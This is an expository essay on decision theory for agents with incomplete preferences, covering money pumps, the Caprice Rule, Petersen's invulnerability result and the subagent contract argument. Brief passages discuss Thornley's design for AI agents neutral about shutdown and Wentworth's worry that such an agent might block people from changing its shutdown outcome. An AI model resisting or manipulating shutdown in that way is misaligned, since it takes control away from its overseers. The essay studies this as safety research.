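If we include the halls, the expected utility of the earlier lottery L over the three cities is

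EU(L) = 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 + 0 × u(Corn Exchange) + 0 × u(Pier Pavilion) = 0.675.

The rival lottery M still has 0.6. We could give the Corn Exchange a utility of 5 and the Pier Pavilion −1,000, or the other way round, and L would beat M by the same 0.075. This holds for every pair of lotteries open to the agent, so all assignments of finite numbers to the two halls lead to the same choices. (Infinite utilities would be a problem, because zero times infinity has no definite value.)

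The agent therefore maximises expected utility over the outcomes it can reach, and its utility function is undefined beyond them. This is compatible with the 1944 theorem, which applies to a chosen set of outcomes. The agent satisfies all four axioms if we leave the demolished halls out of that set. Including them changes neither the agent nor its choices, but it then violates completeness, because the axiom requires it to rank options it has no ranking for, such as a coin toss between Cardiff and the Corn Exchange.

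We shouldn't expect this agent to edit itself to become an expected utility maximiser. If we count only its actual choices, it already is one, because any utilities we assign to the two halls fit every choice it will ever make. If we also count what it would do if somebody offered it a demolished hall, it isn't one, but it has no reason to change.

The inequality n × f > r + s gives the same result. The number of losses n is zero, and so is s, because the new preference would never affect a choice. The edit is then worthwhile only if r is negative. If r is zero, the agent has no reason to form the preference or to avoid it, and it might acquire the preference by accident. For example, the company might tell it to prefer halls with more seats. This instruction would help it choose between halls that are still standing, and would also rank the two that aren't. If storing the extra preference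 used memory, the agent would have a small reason to delete it, as Omohundro suggested.

A preference can also be irrelevant when the outcomes are possible. Benja Fallenstein (2012), in *Why you must maximize expected utility*, imagines that a powerful being called Omega is about to flip a fair coin and invites you to bet by post. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet still gets $1. There is a 3 per cent chance that Omega has had to leave on urgent business, in which case it will probably send you a science-fiction book instead. For an expected utility maximiser, the advantage of betting on heads is

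0.97 × 0.5 × [u($10,000) − u($100)].

The book is equally likely under both bets, so it doesn't appear in this expression, and you can choose correctly without deciding what it is worth to you. An expected utility maximiser can therefore ignore any outcome whose probability it can't change. The fund manager with the Allais preferences can't always do this, because its choice depends on what happens in the other 89 per cent of cases. But it can still ignore an outcome with zero probability, since its weighting function gives w(0) = 0.

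### Deciding now or deciding later

Now suppose the developers might rebuild both halls, and there is a probability p that the agent will have to choose between them. Working out which it prefers takes an amount of effort c. If it does this now, it is certain to spend c. If it waits, it spends c only if it has to choose, so its expected effort is p × c. With c = 1 and p = 0.1, deciding now takes 1 unit of effort and waiting takes 0.1 on average. The agent may also know more about the halls by the time it has to choose.

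Thinking late can be a greater burden than thinking early, for instance if the agent has a week to spare now but would have only a minute when the halls reopened. If the burden is c now and d later, waiting is better as long as p × d is less than c. The agent should decide now only if d is more than ten times c when p is 0.1, or more than a million times c when p is one in a million. When p is zero, waiting is better for any finite d.

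An earlier choice can also reverse the result. Suppose the developers are taking reservations today, and the agent can either reserve a specific hall at no charge or pay h to keep both available. Waiting then costs h + p × c. If h is 0.5, the total is 0.6, and the agent should still wait. If h is 0.95, the total is 1.05, and it should work out its preference today. For a similar reason, Armstrong accepted that an unlosing agent does better to break some circles early.

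These calculations treat each preference separately, which may exaggerate the advantage of waiting. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of halls, each with a 10 per cent chance of coming up, and settling a pair takes one unit of effort. Settling them all now takes 1,000 units, while settling each one when it comes up takes 100 on average. If the agent could settle every pair by working out a single principle, and this took 50 units, it should use the principle. It could wait for the first choice before working the principle out, but it will almost certainly face one, so waiting saves little. If none of the pairs can ever come up, the principle is worth nothing.

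Fallenstein asked a larger version of this question, namely whether it matters if an agent chooses at each moment, with foresight, or chooses once between complete plans, as in Armstrong's ultra choice. One reader of the essay argued that there is no point in choosing everything in advance, because both ways give the same results and choosing in advance would need far more computing power than the universe can hold. Another mentioned the absent-minded driver, who can't remember whether he has already passed an exit. If he works out the best action at each exit without referring to a plan, he may choose differently from what he would have planned before setting off. The first reader doubted that the puzzle shows this. If it does, agents with poor memories have a further reason to decide early.

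### Outcomes that a preference keeps away

Armstrong doesn't elaborate on social signalling, but in a simple case, a client might test the booking agent's taste by asking which demolished hall it would have chosen. The agent can't book any of those halls, but its answer could help it win the client's business. It can make up an answer if the client only wants to hear a good one, but it may need to actually have the preference if the client can inspect its code.

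The words "and similar" could cover a more important case, in which an outcome never happens because others know the agent has a certain preference. Suppose the owner of a hall in Cardiff could gain £3,000 by cancelling the company's booking and letting the hall to somebody else. The company would lose £5,000. The agent could then sue, but the company would recover nothing and spend another £2,000 on fees, while the owner would lose £10,000.

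| What the agent would do after a cancellation | What the owner does | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decide then, by comparing losses | Cancels | £5,000 |
| Let the matter go | Cancels | £5,000 |
| Sue | Honours the booking | Nothing |

This assumes that the owner knows what the agent would do. If the agent waits, suing would turn a loss of £5,000 into a loss of £7,000, so it won't sue, and the owner can predict this. If the agent prefers to sue, the owner would lose £7,000 overall by cancelling, so the owner doesn't cancel.

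An agent with the preference for suing never has to act on it. It might look at its record, conclude that cancellations don't happen, and delete the preference to save memory. The owner would then cancel. So before the agent treats a preference as irrelevant, it should work out how likely it would be to face the relevant choice if it didn't have that preference. The outcomes "cancelled, then sued" and "cancelled, then let go" don't count as unreachable, because their probability depends on whether the agent keeps the preference, unlike the demolished halls, which stay demolished whatever it prefers.

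Deterrence is an exception to Armstrong's rule, since the agent would gain up to £5,000 by settling a preference it will never use. But it doesn't give the agent a general reason to complete its preferences. Preferring to let the matter go would also fill the gap, but it wouldn't save any money. An agent that couldn't compare money with the principle of keeping contracts, and so sued about half the time, would also deter the owner, because a 50 per cent chance of losing £10,000 outweighs a gain of £3,000. And an agent capable of resolute choice could plan to sue and keep to the plan without changing how it ranks the losses. Deterrence works only if the owner can find out what the agent would do, which is easier if the owner can read its code.

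### Options that nobody could offer

Decision theorists had a version of this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Savage's theory requires agents to rank options that nobody could carry out, such as a stroll that is miserable and wet whatever the weather. In his system, an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world, and a constant act assigns the same consequence to every state. Gaifman and Liu's *Context-dependent Utilities* traces the difficulty to the assumption that there is a constant act for every consequence, which Savage's proof uses but he never lists among his postulates.

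One of Savage's own illustrations doesn't fit this assumption. A man is finishing an omelette that his wife began. She has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth egg may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
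| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

A constant act for the six-egg omelette would have to give the man a good six-egg omelette even when the egg is rotten. This is impossible, but the proof requires him to rank that act against everything else. We could replace the omelette with a sum of money that he values equally, which somebody could pay him whether or not the egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu reply that this gives up the theory's main attraction, its ability to evaluate consequences other than winning or losing money or goods.

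Savage does allow for impossible states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls an event null if the agent is indifferent between all acts given that event, the idea being that the agent is certain the event won't happen. If the man is certain that the egg is good, he doesn't care what his acts would lead to if it were rotten. But this allowance covers only states, not consequences. Although "No omelette, five good eggs lost" can now never happen, he must still rank it, because its constant act would bring it about even with a good egg. Savage's allowance also treats the agent as indifferent where Armstrong's agent has a gap in its preferences, though no choice could reveal the difference if the agent can never reach the outcomes.

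Gaifman and Liu show that the theory can do without most of the impossible options. For problems with finitely many events, acts and consequences, they need only two constant acts, one better than the other. Savage's derivation of probabilities already works with two. To find the utility of any act that ranks between them, we look for a bet that the agent finds exactly as good as the act. The bet pays the better outcome if some event happens and the worse one if it doesn't, and the probability of that event is the act's utility. Suppose the two constant acts are getting £10 and getting nothing. If the man finds breaking the egg into the bowl exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of £10, that act has a utility of 0.6, and he never has to consider the miraculous omelette. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes also mention a 2007 result by Bradley that avoids Savage's full set of acts by adding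 structure to the options.

So the mathematics doesn't require an agent to rank outcomes in circumstances where they couldn't occur, but it still requires far more preferences than the agent will use. Even in Gaifman and Liu's version, the man has to rank combinations of acts, where he does one act if some event happens and another if it doesn't, and one of Savage's postulates requires ever finer divisions between events. Many of these combinations are possible but will never come up, and whether it is worth forming preferences about them depends on p, c and d.

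### Staying at home after refusing Rome

There are also outcomes that an agent can reach separately but could never be asked to choose between. The philosopher John Broome discusses a man called Maurice, whose case Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, examines in detail. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He denies that his preferences are circular. If he stayed at home after refusing to go mountaineering, he would look like a coward, and he wouldn't if he had refused Rome. If we count these as different outcomes, he can rank everything in order:

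1. home, having refused Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having refused mountaineering.

This ranking puts "home, having refused Rome" above mountaineering. But nobody can offer Maurice that choice, because if mountaineering is one of his options, staying at home means refusing mountaineering. Broome calls the preferences that can guide a choice practical preferences. He is arguing against moderate Humeans, who hold that no single preference is irrational but some combinations are. Broome argues that if people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, they can explain away any circular preferences by adding preferences that aren't practical. The moderate Humean then has to accept that "rationality does not constrain practical preferences". Broome's own solution is that rationality sometimes requires indifference, for example between the two ways of staying at home, or doesn't allow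 us to count them as different outcomes.

This is awkward for Armstrong's suggestion that the axioms apply only to choices an agent faces. If Maurice can describe outcomes this finely, axioms restricted to the choices he faces will rule out almost nothing. If they apply to every pair of outcomes, he has to form preferences he can't act on. As with Shah's objection, we can resolve this by first deciding what Maurice cares about. If he minds looking like a coward, he loses nothing by making the three choices. If he cares only about where he spends his holiday, his preferences are circular.

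In James Dreier's proposed test, Maurice imagines the impossible choice between "home, having refused Rome" and mountaineering, and his preferences are rational only if he would choose home. Mamou objects that some people who fail this test seem as reasonable as those who pass. He describes Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Nothing in her story suggests that she would choose "home, having refused Rome" over mountaineering. Dreier could reply that an agent should apply the test to every impossible pair, but Mamou finds this requirement implausible, especially when the agent has many options.

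The number of preferences involved supports his view. With three options there are six outcomes of the form "X, having refused Y". They make 15 pairs, of which somebody could directly offer three. With ten options there are 90 such outcomes and 4,005 pairs, of which somebody could directly offer 45. An agent would have to form 3,960 preferences it can't directly act on, just to show that the other 45 are consistent. A philosopher judging Maurice's rationality might want to know about some of those preferences, but forming them is of little use to an agent that only wants to choose well.

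Some of these preferences could become practical if the agent can influence which choices it gets. Suppose a friend asks Maurice whether he would like an invitation to Rome or an invitation to go mountaineering. He knows he would refuse the first and accept the second, so in effect he is choosing between going mountaineering and staying at home after refusing Rome. If he feels that asking for the Rome invitation is a cowardly way to avoid the mountains, then staying at home after asking for it is a different outcome again. If he doesn't, his preference between the two outcomes, which seemed to have no use, can now guide which invitation he asks for.

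### Whether an agent can rule a choice out

Fallenstein's essay starts from a doubt much like Armstrong's. Perhaps you could violate an axiom only in situations where nobody can take advantage of it, which might be inelegant but isn't clearly irrational. Fallenstein also asks what hypothetical choices mean. If an experimenter offers you ten sets of small lotteries in a laboratory, it makes some sense to expect your answers to be consistent. But somebody deciding how to save the world won't face a series of similar situations, so it is unclear why their choices in those hypothetical situations should matter.

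Fallenstein answers that we can't foresee exactly which choices we will face. A perfect reasoner could make one choice between complete plans, which the essay describes as giant lookup tables. People can't do that, so they need general principles. Fallenstein thinks we can still learn something about choosing principles from the perfect reasoner, much as engineers use a theoretically perfect engine to help design real ones. Fallenstein then imagines an AI that can compare all the tables, and a person who has to write the formula it will use to pick one.

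The argument for independence then relies on the explicit assumption that the person can never rule out the AI's facing the relevant choice, whatever lotteries and proportions it involves. This is why the essay requires independence to hold for all of them. Armstrong's agent can rule some choices out, so the argument doesn't fully apply to it. The two positions are compatible because they concern people and agents who know different things. A designer who writes an AI's preferences before knowing where it will work has to assign some probability to a great many choices. Once the AI is at work, it may know that most of them won't come up. The designer could therefore have a good reason to give the AI a complete utility function, even if the AI would have no reason to build one for itself.

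Fallenstein also gives a reason not to let an agent's preferences depend on what it can do. In Fallenstein's example, two AIs have the same programming and beliefs, but one has taken over the stock markets and the other controls the world's nuclear weapons. Their first priority is for the Earth to survive. Their second is to make as many paperclips as possible if they can blow up the Earth within a month, and as many staples as possible if they can't. The AI with the weapons will make paperclips and the other will make staples, so they have a conflict of interest despite their identical programming. Fallenstein concludes that a direction for steering the world should depend only on features of the world, not on which agent is steering.

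A gap in an agent's preferences is less harmful than such an instruction, because an agent with no preference between two outcomes has no reason to obstruct another agent that does prefer one. The danger is that copies of an agent might later fill the same gap in different ways. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of the booking agent, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of having to choose between the two rebuilt halls. Each copy would do well to wait before filling the gap, but there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will face the choice. If the company wants the copies to agree, it may be worth making one decision in advance for all of them.

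An agent can also be wrong about what is impossible. The booking agent gives the Corn Exchange a probability of zero because the records list it as demolished, but developers may only have closed it. If the agent updates strictly by Bayes' rule, it can't correct this mistake, because the rule multiplies the old probability by a number that depends on the evidence, and zero times any number is zero. A very small probability would be wiser. At 1 in 10,000, with c = 1 and no extra penalty for late thinking, the average loss from waiting is still only 0.0001.

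The mistake does harm if the agent needs the preference at short notice, or if it has already let a free reservation lapse. A more accurate probability would have helped, but complete preferences wouldn't have saved the reservation. An expected utility maximiser with a carefully chosen utility for the Corn Exchange would have multiplied that utility by zero and let the reservation lapse too.

### Trades that never come

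The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to bind themselves in ways that complete those preferences. In a discussion with Thornley, Wentworth concedes that the argument has a corner case. If a trade has no chance of coming up, the agent is indifferent between its original preferences and a completed version, because the completed version adds only a preference that the agent will never trade on.

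One of their readers explains how this can make an agent with preferential gaps look like a maximiser. Suppose the booking agent prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, has a preferential gap between each city and the staff training course, and keeps what it has when it has no preference. No utility function fits all of this, because the course would need the same utility as both cities, and the cities must have different utilities. But if nobody will ever offer the agent Cardiff in exchange for the course, we can give Cardiff a utility of 1 and both Amsterdam and the course 0. The agent will swap Amsterdam for Cardiff and refuse to swap Cardiff for the course, as a maximiser with these utilities would. The utilities also wrongly imply that it would swap the course for Cardiff, but its behaviour will never show this because it will never be offered that swap.

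Wentworth suspects that many of Thornley's counterexamples depend on this corner case. They use small decision trees that leave out most trades, which in effect gives those trades a probability of zero. He also points out that the agent in these examples is only indifferent to completing its preferences and never prefers to leave them incomplete. He expects the issue to matter much less in a larger world with many more opportunities to trade.

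He is probably right that few trades are strictly impossible in a large world. But a larger world also contains more outcomes, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of outcomes. A million outcomes make about 500 billion pairs. An agent that received one offer every second for ten years would receive about 315 million offers, enough for less than 0.1 per cent of the pairs. Most pairs would then have a small but nonzero chance of coming up. That chance is enough to end the agent's indifference if completing its preferences uses no resources. If forming each preference does use resources, the agent should still wait to form most of them until it needs them.

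The agent could reduce the work by giving each outcome a number instead of comparing the outcomes in pairs. It would then need a million judgements, which is few compared with 315 million offers. But it could also wait to value each outcome until it received an offer that included it. It would then have a complete utility function by the end of the ten years only if its offers had covered all million outcomes. If it spent those years booking halls in Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam, for example, it would not have a number for the Corn Exchange.

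## An agent that cannot rank some of the outcomes it can reach

The booking agent could leave its gap between the demolished halls open because nobody would ever offer it either of them. It also has a gap between the conference and the staff training course, but the company could hold either of these and may ask the agent to choose next week. Suppose this gap remains whether the conference costs £39,500, £40,000 or £40,500, although the agent always prefers a cheaper conference to a more expensive one. Small changes in the price of the course don't close the gap either.

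Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives the example of having no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, even after chocolate chips are added to the mint. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that such preferences are common in everyday life, but that orthodox decision theory gives no advice to people who have them.

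Thornley wants to build AI agents that have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, so that they neither resist shutdown nor seek it. Two theorems suggest that an agent with complete preferences will rarely be this neutral, because any small advantage to either option would make the agent prefer it. His design therefore needs agents that have gaps in their preferences and do not later fill them.

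### Two money pumps for completeness

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money-pump argument for completeness in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book. Suppose the agent holds a booking for the £40,000 conference.

1. A broker offers to swap the conference for the course. If the agent refuses, the dealing ends.
2. If it accepts, the broker offers to swap the course for the same conference at £40,500.

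The agent has no preference at either step, so it might accept both offers. It would then have the conference at £40,500 when it could have kept it at £40,000, even though it knew about both offers in advance. Thornley calls this a single-souring money pump, because one of the options comes back in a worse version.

In the single-sweetening pump, the agent is offered a better version of the option it started with. The broker again offers the course in exchange for the £40,000 conference, then offers the conference at £39,500 in exchange for the course. The agent might refuse the first offer because it doesn't prefer the course. It would then keep the £40,000 conference, even though making both swaps would have saved the company £500.

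An agent with circular preferences loses money because it prefers each swap the broker proposes. An agent with gaps in its preferences merely lacks a preference against the choices that hurt it, so decision theorists call the money pumps that exploit it non-forcing. How often it loses depends on how it chooses when it has no preference.

| When it has no preference, the agent | Souring pump | Sweetening pump |
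|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | Ends with the £40,500 conference 25% of the time | Is left with the £40,000 conference 50% of the time |
| Keeps what it has | Keeps the £40,000 conference | Is always left with the £40,000 conference |

Wentworth once proposed that an agent keep what it has unless it prefers the offer. This policy completely protects the agent from souring, but it also makes it miss every sweetening.

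### What the cited theorems establish

Thornley claims that no theorem implies that agents must either maximise expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies, based on a survey of the results that writers on AI safety cite. The 1944 theorem and its successors, by Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, connect axioms to utility functions but do not involve losses. Cox's theorem gives conditions under which degrees of belief behave like probabilities. Dutch book arguments do involve sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, so an agent could satisfy them and have any preferences at all.

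The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated policies. It shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it doesn't apply to an agent that cannot rank some outcomes.

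Omohundro's 2007 paper claimed to derive the expected utility theorem from an absence of vulnerabilities. Thornley finds that it overlooks completeness, and so treats non-circular preferences as though they ranked every outcome. It also overlooks continuity. The first mistake alone invalidates the derivation, because preferences can be non-circular and still leave some outcomes unranked.

Money-pump arguments concern losses, but Thornley says that they aren't theorems, because they rely on substantive assumptions about how agents choose. Anyone could turn one into a theorem by including its assumptions in the statement, so the dispute is really about whether capable AI agents would satisfy those assumptions. Thornley thinks that the money pumps for completeness rely on the doubtful assumption that the agent ignores options it has already turned down.

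### The Caprice Rule on both trees

Thornley named his alternative after a rule that the philosopher Brian Weatherson devised for agents with several probability functions. The Caprice Rule lets an agent choose on a whim between options it can't rank, within three limits:

- It never picks an option that it disprefers to another option on offer.
- Once it has turned something down, it never picks anything that it disprefers to what it turned down.
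- If it foresees that it could reach a certain result, it never settles for anything that it disprefers to that result.

In the souring pump, the agent works as follows.

1. It foresees three possible results: the £40,000 conference, the course and the £40,500 conference. It disprefers only the last of these to another, so it may keep the conference or swap it for the course.
2. If it swaps, it has turned down the £40,000 conference. It disprefers the £40,500 conference to that, so it refuses the second offer and keeps the course.

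In the sweetening pump, it works as follows.

1. It foresees the £40,000 conference, the course and the £39,500 conference. It disprefers the £40,000 conference to the £39,500 one, so it can't settle for what it has, and it swaps for the course.
2. It may now keep the course or take the £39,500 conference, because it disprefers neither to anything it could have had.

Thornley also shows that remembering past refusals never makes the agent act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it can take X now or move on to a choice between Y and Z. It moves on only if it doesn't prefer X to both. If it prefers X to Y, the rule then makes it take Z. This would go against a preference only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would prefer X to both Y and Z, and it wouldn't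 have moved on.

Resolute choice therefore requires much less of an agent with gaps in its preferences than of the fund manager, because the agent uses its plan only to choose between options when it prefers neither. Some philosophers consider resolute choice irrational, but Thornley replies that an engineer only needs it to be possible for an agent to keep to its plan, and that this is clearly possible.

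An agent that follows the Caprice Rule is not an expected utility maximiser, because away from money pumps its choices still reveal the gaps in its preferences. For example, it could swap the conference for the course, swap back, and then refuse a cheaper version of the course. One reader objected that a maximiser whose favourite outcome is the conference could do the same, because it need not take the shortest route to the outcome it wants. That is true of a single history, but, as with the unlosing agent, the two agents differ in what they would have done if the offers had been different.

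### Petersen's result

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) extends this defence from small examples to finite decision trees in general, including those with chance events. He starts from a rule by the philosopher Richard Bradley, who argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) that rational preferences needn't be complete or even transitive. They need only satisfy Suzumura consistency, which forbids any circle of options in which the agent finds each option at least as good as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. The booking agent's circle of cities violates this condition, but its inability to rank the conference against the course doesn't.

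Under Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, the agent discards every option that it ranks below another, and then any option that it finds exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality applies this rule to plans, and also requires the agent to avoid any surviving plan that it ranked below another plan at an earlier stage. Like the Caprice Rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality never requires the agent to choose against a preference.

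Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and he proves that his rule is sufficient for this. The proofs cover different ways of handling a series of choices:

- A naive agent ends up only with results that were acceptable from the start. Where chance is involved, the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
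- A foresighted agent gets the same guarantee without that restriction.
- A resolute agent is safe by construction, because it carries out a plan that it found acceptable at the start.

The foresighted agent needs the memory. Petersen shows that it can still miss a sure gain if it reasons backwards using Bradley's rule alone.

He then considers whether the rule would gradually make the agent behave as though it had no gaps, an effect he calls trammelling. Suppose the agent believes it faces a single choice between the £40,000 conference and the course, and takes the course. A broker then unexpectedly offers it the £40,500 conference. The agent has a gap between this conference and the course, but it has already turned down something better than this conference, so the rule requires it to keep the course. It therefore acts as if it preferred the course.

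Petersen proves that such surprises can't remove all of the agent's freedom. He divides the options into classes so that the agent can compare two options exactly when they are in the same class. All the conferences would form one class and all the courses another. However many offers the agent gets, its choice between the best conference and the best course it is ever offered stays arbitrary. With ten classes, the agent can still choose freely among at least ten options.

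The proof assumes that comparability is transitive, which is a strong assumption for ordinary gaps. The agent can't compare the £40,000 conference with the course, but it would surely prefer the course to a conference costing £4 million. It can also compare the two conferences with each other, so comparability isn't transitive here and the options don't divide into classes of mutually comparable ones. The assumption suits Thornley's shutdown design much better, because he wants a gap between early and late shutdown that no improvement to either could close.

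Wentworth has a different objection, which is that Petersen's agent in effect completes its preferences at the start. Once it has picked a plan, it acts like an agent with complete preferences, and trammelling seems absent only because nobody knew beforehand which plan it would pick. In the shutdown case, he worries that the agent would pick either a plan in which people press the button or one in which they don't, and then stop anyone from changing the result.

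Petersen's essay compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that stands five metres from both a bale of hay and a bucket of water, and can't rank the two. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it was free to go to the water instead. This is a good answer to whether the mule has a gap in its preferences, but it doesn't settle Wentworth's question, which is what the mule would do to a farmer who stood in its path.

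### A committee that signs a contract

The main argument for filling gaps comes from Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Wentworth had argued that an agent with gaps is like a committee of expected utility maximisers who each have a veto, and that such a committee can avoid exploitation without becoming a maximiser itself. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares persuaded him that he had overlooked contracts between the members.

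In the example, John and David have to share a pizza, and they value the toppings differently.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David share a pizza and receive three offers to exchange it for one with a randomly chosen topping. They accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. As a committee, they cannot rank anchovy against either pepperoni or mushroom, although both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

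Before the offers begin, they could sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. John would allow trades from mushroom to anchovy, and David would allow trades from anchovy to pepperoni. If both trades happened equally often, the chance of anchovy would stay the same, while pepperoni would become more likely and mushroom less likely. To make the two trades equally frequent, the contract uses a random draw at the signing to decide whether each of them actually gives up his veto.

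To see how this works in numbers, suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. Without a contract, they finish with anchovy 16.8 per cent of the time. If John alone gives up his veto, this rises to 22.4 per cent. If both do, it falls to 15.2 per cent. So John should give up his veto for certain and David should give his up with a probability q that restores the original figure:

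22.4 − 7.2q = 16.8, which gives q = 7/9.

| Final topping | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% |

The contract moves 4.8 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else. Each man values pepperoni one unit of utility more than mushroom, so each gains 0.048 units on average.

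A utility function fits the committee's ranking of the toppings after the draw. If David gives up his veto, the committee ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If he keeps it, anchovy and pepperoni stay unranked against each other, but the committee now prefers both to mushroom, so the function can give them the same number. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with such gaps are unstable, because there is always some contract that improves on them by the agent's original standards.

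Neither man would sign the contract if the effort of arranging it outweighed his gain, which is 0.048 in this example. Readers added that negotiations can fail. One imagined John and David slowly dying on a desert island, where a boat with room for only one of them may come. Neither will agree to a contract that simply saves the other, and one may kill the other before they agree on anything.

*Why Not Subagents?* also lists difficulties of its own. The two men may disagree about which offers are likely, so there may be no probabilities that both accept. The model also assumes that they think ahead when they sign but never trade down in the hope of trading up later. And the value of holding a topping changes as they learn what other people want to trade. One reader inferred from this last point that the completed ranking would keep changing with the agent's forecasts, while its original,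 incomplete preferences stayed the same. If so, the agent would not be maximising a fixed utility function over toppings.

Even a settled ranking of toppings wouldn't determine how the committee treats risk. Garrabrant's couple also made a contract, and it made them violate independence. When a reader raised this, Wentworth replied that he hadn't looked into independence and didn't know how the two arguments fit together. So the contract argument supports completeness over outcomes, which is only part of what an expected utility maximiser needs.

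### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley replies that the committee does badly only because its veto rule is myopic. If John and David knew that an offer of anchovy would lead to an offer of pepperoni, the Caprice Rule would require them to give up mushroom. They would then avoid the dominated result without needing a contract.

He argues that an agent that foresees the series of offers can avoid dominated strategies by following the Caprice Rule, so it has no need to fill its gaps. An agent that doesn't foresee them may miss a better result, but it won't know that the result was available, so the loss gives it no reason to change. He compares this myopic agent to someone who fails to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

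The remaining cases are those in which a designer with foresight chooses a myopic agent's preferences, or evolution or training does the equivalent. Thornley accepts that filling gaps in the agent's preferences can help here. But he says this conclusion differs from the traditional one, that the agent itself would notice its losses and reform. Designers would also still be free to keep the gaps if they wanted them for safety.

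He adds that even the far-sighted designer needs to know something about which pumps are likely. Suppose the designer expects one of two pumps, each with a probability of 0.5:

- The agent chooses between the conference and the course. If it picks the course, it can then swap it for a cheaper conference.
- The agent chooses between the conference and the course. If it picks the conference, it can then swap it for a cheaper course.

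The agent can't tell which pump it is in, and it picks the conference with probability p. It follows a dominated strategy if it picks the conference in the first pump or the course in the second. The chance of this is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

Committing the agent to the conference or to the course makes no difference. But if the first pump has a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4, always picking the course reduces the agent's chance of being pumped to 0.4, and only foresight can reduce it further.

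Thornley also warns against aiming to minimise the chance of a dominated strategy. Suppose a myopic agent has £100 and can exchange it for £10. The exchange has a 60 per cent chance of leading to £101, and otherwise the agent is stuck with £10. Always exchanging gives a 40 per cent chance of a dominated strategy, compared with 60 per cent for never exchanging. But an agent that always exchanges ends up with £64.60 on average, less than the £100 it would have kept by never exchanging.

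That warning weakens his own example of the two equally likely pumps, because his calculation covers only the choice between the conference and the course. Suppose the agent tosses a coin whenever it has no preference. The ordinary conference and the ordinary course then each have a 37.5 per cent chance, and the cheaper version of each has a 12.5 per cent chance. If the designer commits the agent to always accept the cheaper offer, each of the four outcomes has a 25 per cent chance. The chance of a dominated strategy is still 0.5, but the agent gets a cheaper conference or course twice as often, with the same overall split between conferences and courses. Wentworth and Lorell have this kind of improvement in mind.

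### When the agent doesn't know which offers will come

Wentworth answers the dilemma by describing an agent in between, which thinks ahead but doesn't know which trades it will get to make. When John and David get an offer of anchovy, they may not know whether an offer of pepperoni will follow. Wentworth thinks rules like Caprice rely on the simplicity of small decision trees, in which the agent knows everything that is coming.

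Thornley replies that the rule extends easily to this case. Suppose the agent holds the £40,000 conference and can swap it for the course. If it swaps, there is a 50 per cent chance that it will then be offered the £39,500 conference, which it would accept with probability q. Swapping is therefore a lottery with a 0.5q chance of the £39,500 conference and the course otherwise. The agent compares this lottery with the £40,000 conference and takes whichever it prefers. If it has no preference, he says, neither choice is dominated.

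A reader disagreed, arguing that keeping the £40,000 conference is dominated after all by swapping and then taking the cheaper conference if it is offered. The reader's reason was that an agent that swaps gets the same conference for £500 less whenever the offer comes, and a result incomparable with keeping the conference whenever it doesn't.

Thornley and the reader were using different tests for whether one lottery dominates another state by state. Thornley's test requires the dominating lottery to give a result at least as good in every state and a better one in some. The reader's test also allowed states in which the results are incomparable. Thornley objects that this looser test leads to circular preferences, as a single coin toss can illustrate.

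| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Course | Course | Course |
| First gamble | Dearer course | Cheaper conference |
| Conference | Conference | Conference |
| Second gamble | Dearer conference | Cheaper course |

By the looser test, each option beats the one below it, and the second gamble beats the course, so the preferences form a circle. For example, the course beats the first gamble because it is better on heads and incomparable on tails. The same coin works for every comparison, so Thornley doesn't need to rearrange the states to produce the circle. An agent that adopted the looser test to avoid money pumps would therefore acquire circular preferences, which are the easiest kind to money-pump.

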